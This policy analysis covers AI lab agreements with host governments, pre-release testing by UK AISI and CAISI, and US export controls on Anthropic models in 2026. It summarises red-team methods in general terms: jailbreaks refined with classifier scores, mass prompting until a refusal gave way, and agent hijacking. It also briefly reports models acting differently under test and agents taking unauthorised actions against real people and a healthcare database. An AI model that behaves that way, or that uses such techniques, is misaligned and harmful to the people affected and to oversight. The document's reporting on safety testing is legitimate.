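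The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, is mainly about using AI in public services. Under it, the company will continue its research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks, but it has no clause on access. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative. Cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, as well as safety research and work on safeguards.

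Access to models for testing does not depend only on these memoranda. They promise UK AISI priority access from DeepMind but not from Anthropic, yet it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos. It had also worked with DeepMind on model testing for two years before the 2025 memorandum, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The written promise seems to have followed an existing working relationship, and a country that copied the DeepMind clause without building one would probably get less from it.

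DeepMind is also a special case because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. Its agreement is therefore some evidence that local presence helps, but a headquarters with many researchers is very different from a sales office in Singapore or Sydney. The party to the agreement is still Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. Anthropic's American parent company is likewise the party to its agreements with Australia and Japan, and OpenAI's memorandum with Japan is with OpenAI OpCo, another American company. A promise from the company that controls the models is worth more than one from a local subsidiary. Because these agreements are with the American companies, a government can also obtain such a promise from a lab that has no local office.

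The table compares the main agreements. Where a government has released only a summary or statement, the full document may contain terms that are not public.

| Signatories and date | Safety commitments | Early access | Incident notice | Commercial terms | Legal force | Publication of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges with the safety institute; safety research | None | None | Data centres, skills, public-service adoption; no preference in procurement | None intended | Full text |
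| Japan and Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of information on evaluation methods | None in summary | None in summary | None in summary | Not stated | Official summary |
| Japan and OpenAI, May 2026 | Exploring cooperation on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity | None in summary | None in summary | None in summary | Not stated | Official summary |
| South Korea and OpenAI, June 2026 | Methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields; Korean-language tests | None announced | None announced | None; a separate ministry memorandum dates from October 2025 | Not stated | Announcement only |
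| South Korea and Anthropic, June 2026 | Korean-language evaluation; red-teaming of agents | None announced | Exchange of cyber-threat information, with no announced duty to report | Public-sector adoption | Not stated | Announcements only |
| Singapore and OpenAI, May 2026 | None announced | None announced | None announced | Over S$300 million, over 200 jobs, training | Not stated | Press release |
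| Singapore and Anthropic, October 2026 | Technical exchanges on evaluation and testing standards | No priority access, according to Anthropic | Exchanges on incident response, with no announced duty to report | Adoption, skills, economic data | Not stated | Announcements only |
| Canada and Cohere, August 2025 | Research with the safety institute | None announced | None announced | AI in government operations | Not stated | Announcements only |
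| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with UK AISI | None | None | Public services, start-ups, infrastructure | Not binding | Full text |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible information-sharing programme and safety research | None | None | Public- and private-sector adoption, infrastructure | Not binding | Full text |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Information exchange and joint research | "Priority technical access" | None | Public services, education, scientific tools | Not binding; runs for 36 months | Full text |

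The labs and governments have set figures for the commercial parts of these agreements, such as OpenAI's spending and jobs in Singapore, but not for the safety parts. No lab has publicly promised a host government a minimum number of models to test, a period of access before release, or a deadline for reporting an incident.

### What a non-binding agreement can do

A memorandum can still make cooperation easier inside both organisations. An official who wants to spend a month on a joint project can show a superior that the minister has approved the subject, and a researcher at the lab can do the same. A memorandum also gives both sides a reason to meet. After South Korea signed with Anthropic, a director general at the science ministry met Anthropic's Chris Ciauri to discuss what the safety and cybersecurity work should cover.

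A memorandum can also lead to more precise agreements. A lab will not share unpublished test results unless it knows who will see them, and a safety institute may need to protect classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. The two can settle these matters in a confidentiality contract, which can be binding even if the memorandum is not. Alongside the United Kingdom's general memorandum with DeepMind, UK AISI and the company signed a research agreement that provides for shared data, joint publications and projects on two named subjects. One is monitoring the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Australia left room for such agreements, but the general text it published names no contact and has no confidentiality rules.

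Publishing a memorandum also gives the company a reason to keep its promises, because breaking a public promise may damage its reputation. Anthropic sells Claude partly on its reputation for safety, and journalists or members of parliament could embarrass it by asking how many joint evaluations it has held with Australia. This pressure works only when a promise is specific enough to break, and Anthropic could satisfy a promise of "technical exchanges" with one meeting a year.

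Memoranda between governments can make up for some of what the labs have not promised. Under its May 2026 agreement with the United Kingdom, Australia aims to share information on new capabilities and risks and to do joint research on testing. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), signed in March, is meant to support cooperation between the two countries' safety institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. UK AISI has used models that the other institutes have not, so an Australian tester may learn more from a colleague in London than from Anthropic's office in Sydney. But a lab that gives UK AISI confidential results can probably limit what the institute passes on.

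### What it cannot do

Google DeepMind's memorandum with the United Kingdom runs for 36 months, but it is non-binding, so the company can legally stop cooperating sooner. British officials also agreed that taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for government work. This is sensible procurement practice, and it stops a lab from using early access to gain favour, but it also makes it hard for the government to threaten a lab with the loss of contracts to deter it from ending access.

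An agreement can still lead to commercial work. The British government later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public information website, and the company described the project as building on the 2025 memorandum. The project follows naturally from the memorandum, which was about exploring uses of AI in public services, so it does not show that the government favoured Anthropic. But the company gained a prominent government customer, which may have been worth more to it than anything it gave up in the memorandum.

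A host government also cannot use a memorandum to compel a company to report something embarrassing. OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid publicity when one of its agents breached an Australian healthcare database in June 2026, and Australians learned of the breach only in September. A general promise to exchange information would have given the government grounds to complain but no power to penalise the company. A legal duty to report by a deadline would at least have made the delay an offence.

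The agreements also do nothing for governments that have not signed one. South Korea found this in 2026 when it sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed many governments. Korean officials met Anthropic in May and asked for information that would help them deal with vulnerabilities early, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues*. They also wanted to join Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. According to DigitalToday, the obstacles were that the White House opposed expanding the project and that South Korea had no memorandum with Anthropic.

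South Korea did not need a memorandum to gain access. When Anthropic extended the project to fifteen countries on 2 June, the roughly 150 new members reportedly included South Korea's internet security agency, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. About ten days later, American export controls cut off the South Korean members before they had made practical use of the model, according to SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*. The ministry announced its memorandum with Anthropic the following week, but having one earlier would not have allowed South Korea to overrule Washington. British access lapsed in September for a similar reason, despite Britain's much longer relationship with the labs.

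### Whether voluntary agreements bring cooperation sooner

Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that they are faster than legislation, and governments can sign them quickly. The Australian government launched its National AI Plan in late 2025 and had a memorandum with Anthropic by April 2026. South Korea's agreement with the company grew out of a meeting between its science minister and Amodei in February and was ready by June. A government that wants a law has to draft it, consult on it, get it through parliament and hire people to enforce it, and the labs may release several more generations of models in that time.

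Europe's experience also supports this argument. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models, but Constantin reports that it has struggled to get access, including to Mythos. UK AISI, which had no such powers, tested Mythos. A lab can answer a legal demand slowly and through its lawyers, and it has little reason to volunteer anything.

The comparison is less favourable to voluntary agreements once it includes other countries. Singapore also relies on a voluntary agreement with Anthropic and has a long record of testing AI, yet it gets no priority access to unreleased models. Sellitto instead pointed out that organisations there could apply to the company's cyber verification programme, as organisations anywhere can. Britain's advantage therefore probably owes more to UK AISI's skilled staff and early start than to its agreements being voluntary. Signing quickly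 does not guarantee quick results either. OpenAI and South Korea had not yet chosen their tasks when they signed, and Australia had not finished setting up its institute.

Opponents also worry that a government with a friendly agreement will put off legislation. Australia is a counterexample, at least so far. On 10 November 2026, seven months after the memorandum, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies. The plans include compulsory reporting of security breaches, independent checks of frontier models and a new safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The memorandum left the government free to regulate, but the government acted after a series of hacking incidents, including the one involving OpenAI's agent, and might have waited much longer without them.

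Voluntary promises can be more specific than those in the bilateral agreements. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published the day before Albanese's announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Canada, France and four other countries signed too. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) points out that Google and the US government did not sign, and that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the promises. The labs may have offered more because the hacking incidents had made voluntary assurances more valuable to them.

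A host government could ask for similar precision in its own agreement while it prepares a law. Australia could easily start by asking Anthropic to sign the promises it has already announced, to hold joint evaluations and share its findings, and to add a named contact and a date for the first test. Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse, and the institute would have specific commitments to ask the Sydney office about.

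## Who gets to test models before release

Before Anthropic and Australia's safety institute can hold the joint evaluations that the company announced, they have to agree on which model the institute will test and when, how much the testers may learn about the model's safeguards, and who may read the results. Their memorandum leaves these questions open. The British and American institutes have worked them out with the labs over several years, and their practice is the best guide to what a host country is asking for when it requests early access.

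### How a test works

Labs decide whether government institutes can test their models before release, and which version to hand over. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, and OpenAI calls its work with CAISI voluntary too. The choice of version matters more now that companies sell agents as well as chatbots, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with a working login. A future British testing law would have to define whether a test covers only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The American government can also interfere with access. In September 2026 it asked labs to withhold new models from UK AISI, then dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times'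 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

With the most basic access, a tester types requests into the ordinary interface, as a customer would. This is enough to check whether the product refuses dangerous requests, but not whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or its safeguards are blocking it. If the model has the knowledge, someone who later gets around the safeguards will be able to obtain it, so testers also want a version with weaker safeguards or none. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

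Anthropic has described the deepest access. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it gave both institutes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. It also gave them access to its classifiers, separate programs that screen messages for dangerous content. Testers could see the score a classifier gave each message and learn whether a change in wording had brought them closer to getting through. Anthropic also shared internal documents on how the safeguards work, which weaknesses it already knew about and what its content rules prohibit. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute tools and safeguard details that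 are not public.

Testers get varying amounts of time, but even a short test can expose serious flaws. UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Subtler flaws take longer to find because testers first have to learn how the defences work. Anthropic found that sustained work exposed more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation, and it kept in daily contact with the government teams during critical phases. A local engineer could make that contact easier in Singapore, where the working day barely overlaps with San Francisco's. London has the same problem, but some of the labs' researchers work there.

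Some tests measure what a model can do. UK AISI tested whether models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and found that they could finish it much faster. Other tests measure how well a model's safeguards work. The Star describes four testers asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. UK AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour during it, which would make a reassuring result much less reliable.

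Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. It changed its testing procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). A lab that fears such accidents has a reason to withhold unreleased models from inexperienced institutes, although this one happened at probably the most experienced institute outside the United States.

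The testers report the flaws they find to the developer, which tries to repair them and tells the testers what it has done. UK AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has no power to delay a release. The lab decides whether the findings are bad enough to postpone a launch. Anthropic mentions many repairs but no postponement in its account of the 2025 tests. UK AISI's researchers also do not learn how the labs train their best models, so they may find a dangerous ability without knowing where it came from or whether the next model will have more of it.

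### What the British and American institutes have tested

Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The institute later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, which NIST does not name. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which presumably lets the testers check a model's answers against secret knowledge about weapons.

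A foreign government that hopes to rely on American test results has reason for caution. In November 2026, the Associated Press report *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) said that officials at the institute, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI already received recent "core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, eWeek reports. Anthropic says both institutes tested its classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. UK AISI was also the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Google DeepMind has expanded its partnership with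 UK AISI from testing to joint research, for which it shares models, data and ideas (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The best-documented repair was to Anthropic's classifiers. Government testers developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of just blocking that technique. The company says testers found flaws both before and after release but does not date this one, so the redesign may have come after customers were already using the model.

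CAISI's testers attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online, by combining ordinary flaws in its software with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to change the products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

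These accounts come from the labs and the institutes, all of which want their partnership to look useful. But the repairs are specific, and a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own products, so early access probably does make models safer, at least against misuse. A host country benefits from the repairs even if its own institute took no part, because its citizens use the same models. Without taking part, however, it doesn't learn in advance which flaws remain.

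### Control over what testers publish

In the autumn of 2026 the labs began inviting private reviewers to work inside their companies, which is known as embedded evaluation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that such reviewers should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. On 13 October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish (BNN Bloomberg, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

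The companies feared that reviewers would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having lab employees watch the reviewers work and barring reviewers from working inside two labs at once. Such precautions are understandable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, knowing how much computing power a lab used to train a model is valuable to a competitor, but it also helps a reviewer judge how capable the next model will be. Another person who knew of the labs' past dealings with reviewers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

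*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that reviewers it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to check and approve what newer firms write until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over an entire report, but it normally removes confidential details, and reviewers are allowed to disclose that it made large cuts.

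If Anthropic applied its distinction between old and new partners to governments, young safety institutes would be at a disadvantage. An institute with no record of working with the company would need approval to publish, which would make it hard to build a public reputation for independence. However, the reports concern private reviewers, and a government can still use a finding it isn't allowed to publish. It can decide not to buy the product or, if the confidentiality terms allow, warn its banks or hospitals.

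Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because it cannot safely publish everything. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

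### What the other countries have received

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it did not give the model to the institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada or Australia for safety testing. The labs' memoranda with Japan and South Korea deal with testing methods, and the parties have not said whether either institute will receive a model before release. An institute may have tested an unreleased model confidentially.

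Michael Sellitto confirmed on 14 October 2026 that Singapore gets no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models. At the opening of Anthropic's Singapore office that day, Ben Mann said that nobody really knows what a new model can do when Anthropic trains it, and that working with safety institutes in Singapore and elsewhere was important for understanding the risks, Koh reports. This is a good argument for testing models before release. Anthropic could act on it without a local office, but had not done so in Singapore by the day its office opened.

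The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, negotiated access to Mythos while Anthropic was restricting the model to selected users, according to ASPI Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*. The agency wanted to use Mythos to check for cyber vulnerabilities, which can help it repair weaknesses in government networks before attackers find them. In a safety test, the agency would instead examine Mythos itself and tell Anthropic what to fix. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a study of Australia's access to frontier AI, notes that Anthropic admitted Australian organisations only when it later expanded the access programme.

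South Korea's internet security agency had the same kind of access for about ten days in June. Both countries received Mythos through their cybersecurity agencies as a tool for defence, with no announced role for their safety institutes. A government that wants early access may therefore do better to send its cyber agency to negotiate than to wait for its safety institute to mature. It would then learn more about the weaknesses in its own networks than about the model.

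### Why a lab may prefer a skilled tester to a host government

UK AISI has far more money than most of its counterparts. Merchant puts its budget at £66 million a year (A$132 million), about twelve times that of Canada's institute (C$10 million, or A$11 million) and nearly eighteen times that of Australia's (A$7.5 million).

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star, though the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Technical staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000. At that salary, Australia's entire budget for its own institute would pay for about 26 people, with nothing left for computers or offices. Even the British salaries are low for the field, and many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

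An outside test requires a lab's engineers to prepare special versions of the model, explain the safeguards and answer questions during the busy weeks before a launch. Each additional tester also increases the risk that secrets leak. In return, the lab wants to hear about flaws its own staff have missed. Anthropic says governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of threats, which they can combine with machine learning skills. A lab cannot easily hire people who know which details about a weapon are secret, so a good government team is worth some trouble even when its country is a small market.

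A second or third institute adds much less if it runs the same tests as the first. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for evaluating models, and other national institutes already use it. This makes it cheaper to start a new institute, but a lab learns little when another country's testers repeat a British test. Merchant points out that ten governments now belong to the international network of testing institutes, and that government testing capacity is no longer scarce. A smaller institute would have to offer something the British lack, such as testers who know how people in its country phrase dangerous requests.

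A host government can offer customers and goodwill, but a lab can get both without sharing an unreleased model, as Anthropic did in Singapore. The day after Sellitto confirmed that Singapore had no priority access, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR. METR has no market or tax revenue to offer, but it had spent the past year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic had also joined other companies in pledging to the White House that it would work with outside evaluators, so METR's skill may not be the only reason it got access.

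The Star reports that CAISI will receive about US$10 million this year, roughly a ninth of UK AISI's annual budget, yet it has agreements with five leading developers. CAISI can draw on experts from across the American government, but its access suggests that money and skill aren't all that matters. Four of the five developers are American companies and the fifth is owned by one, and a lab has good reason to please the government that can restrict its exports. No host country in Asia-Pacific has comparable power over the labs, so building skill as Britain has is more realistic for these countries than relying on authority as the United States can.

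### Whether offices came before access

The table lists the dates of offices and agreements alongside what each country is known to have received. It includes access to Mythos while Anthropic was restricting the model, because few people outside the company could use it then.

| Country | Office | Agreement | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, headquartered in London since before UK AISI existed | Anthropic, February 2025; OpenAI, July 2025; Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Recent core models from all three labs before release; Mythos for safety testing, April 2026 |
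| Japan | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic, October 2025; OpenAI, May 2026 | None in the official summaries |
| Singapore | OpenAI, late 2024; Google DeepMind, November 2025; Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026; Anthropic, October 2026 | No priority access to unreleased Anthropic models |
| South Korea | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, June 2026 | Mythos for the internet security agency, June 2026, for about ten days |
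| Australia | Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos for the Signals Directorate by June 2026 |
| Canada | OpenAI, remote staff only in September 2026 | Data centre framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, September 2026 | None in the framework |

Japan provides the best evidence that a local office, even with a signed agreement, is not enough to secure early access. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it had had an office in Tokyo and an agreement with the Japanese institute for more than five months, but UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. Anthropic had also had an office in Bengaluru for about two months.

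Australia fits the hopeful view better. Its memorandum and Anthropic's Sydney office both date from April, and the Signals Directorate had access to Mythos by June. Staff in Sydney may have helped by introducing the agency to the right people. But the agency is highly respected and already works closely with American intelligence, so it had a good case for access without the office's help. South Korea joined the Mythos programme in the same month that Anthropic's Seoul office opened, before it had a memorandum with the company. Anthropic was pursuing customers, an agreement and cyber cooperation there at about the same time, and any one of these could have helped the others.

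In Britain, testing came before the written agreements. Google DeepMind's London headquarters may have made it easier for the company to start working with UK AISI, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco, also gave the institute their models.

Six countries are too few to separate the effect of an office from that of a capable institute or a close alliance with the United States. Most evidence on restricted access also comes from one company's decisions about one model. Singapore's case is weaker evidence than it seems because Sellitto spoke on the day the office opened, before its staff could have changed the policy. Anthropic's next restricted model will be a better test, since all five of its Asia-Pacific offices will already be open when access begins. If testers in Tokyo or Singapore get the model at the same time as testers in London, the offices' influence will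 be worth studying further.

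## How the US government can override access agreements

The US government can prevent an American lab from keeping a promise of early access. Twice in 2026, it moved to limit allied countries' access to American models. In June it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

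### The June directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive work. The programme had begun in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, ordering it not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. The order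 applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and it could not check users' nationality in real time. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, three Australian academics, explain that a cloud provider knows roughly where its users are but not which passports they hold. If Anthropic had blocked all foreign traffic, a French engineer in California could still have used Fable 5, and users can also disguise their location.

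In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that one narrow weakness should not force it to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can send this notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, quickly because it does not have to publish a rule first. S&P Global (2026)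 reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

To use these powers, the department had to treat access to a model as an export, although the model never leaves its server. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also an odd basis for banning access by Canadians.

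The department's best reply may be that a customer could extract some of the technology without holding a copy, by asking the model an enormous number of questions and training a rival model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. People can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

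The government lifted the controls before any court had ruled on them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Four members of Congress from both parties had already written to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Hyland-Wood and colleagues expect the government would have responded to a ruling against it by changing the regulations, so such a ruling might have helped allied countries only briefly.

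### How access returned

The government restored access in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved partners without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing's foreign partners.

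In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

The company also published a list of commitments to the US government. It will provide expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the government's testers, quickly notify officials of serious ways around the safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continues earlier work, but the commitments are much more specific than the "technical exchanges" that Anthropic promised Australia. The list came 18 days after the US government showed that it could take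 a product off the market, which no host country in Asia-Pacific has done to a frontier lab.

### What allied governments were told

Users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to the University of Surrey. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) noted that the order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan or the United Kingdom, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

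Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Members of the House of Lords asked on 16 June whether the United States would lift the controls if Anthropic fixed the flaw. A minister replied that the government was in touch with Washington but could not speak for the US on export controls (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

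The minister also told the Lords that UK AISI had tested both models before their launch. One peer said the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay such launches. The minister did not address the details. Britain had early access but no power to stop a release, whereas the United States got the same models withdrawn within hours of sending a letter.

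Allied leaders had a chance to raise the matter at the G7 summit in France that month, which Trump and Dario Amodei both attended. They discussed a possible "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, says they reached no firm conclusion and did not discuss the directive itself.

Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, called the controls "teething problems". The United States Studies Centre in Sydney was more concerned, because Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview.

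### How Britain lost early access and got it back

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. It announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to admit others. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future. Officials in London worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

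On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said the government could ask this of the labs "because they're American companies" and had done the same with every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, so any such policy had until recently left time for British tests.

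The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal, and The Telegraph reported on 11 October that he had succeeded. According to The Straits Times' summary of the report, labs could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the Trump administration. Narayan confirmed the news the next day. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States, and credited a recent AI summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

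The suspension is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report to The Telegraph's. It actually lasted longer, since Ruberry had reported on 9 September, 32 days before the reversal, that Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. The reversal also came too late for UK AISI to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, so the first customers had already received the model with any flaws that UK AISI might have found.

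After the reversal, Narayan said he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

### Why Britain is a demanding test

Britain lost access even though it had Google DeepMind's headquarters, memoranda with all three labs, the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and ministers who could complain directly to the White House. Host countries hope such advantages will secure access, and Britain had more of them than any other host. Its loss shows that a local presence, a memorandum and a skilled institute do not guarantee access, even together. Japan and Australia host smaller lab offices and have less experienced institutes, so they have no reason to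 expect better protection.

Google DeepMind may have been an exception. Press reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the White House request, but not DeepMind. DeepMind was the only lab that had promised Britain "priority technical access" in writing. Officials may have been less inclined to ask because DeepMind is based in London, or it may have had no model close to release. The US government could still have made the same request of DeepMind's American parent.

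### Four ways Washington controls access

The US government can affect a foreign institute's access in several ways, and some are much harder for a host country to challenge than others.

| Method | How it works | Examples in 2026 | Whether the lab can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | The Commerce Department requires a licence before foreigners can use a model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Only at the risk of criminal charges, though it can go to court |
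| Informal request | Officials ask a lab to limit a release or withhold a model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June; models for UK AISI, September | Legally yes, but it may fear a formal order |
| American testing first | A lab gives the US government a model before other partners | Executive order of 2 June | Legally yes |
| Staged release | A lab admits chosen partners before the public | Anthropic's Project Glasswing; OpenAI's Daybreak | The labs chose partners themselves until the government began approving the lists |

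An export control is the most severe of these, but also the easiest to contest. The department must issue it in writing and cite a law, so customers can sue and members of Congress can ask for the evidence.

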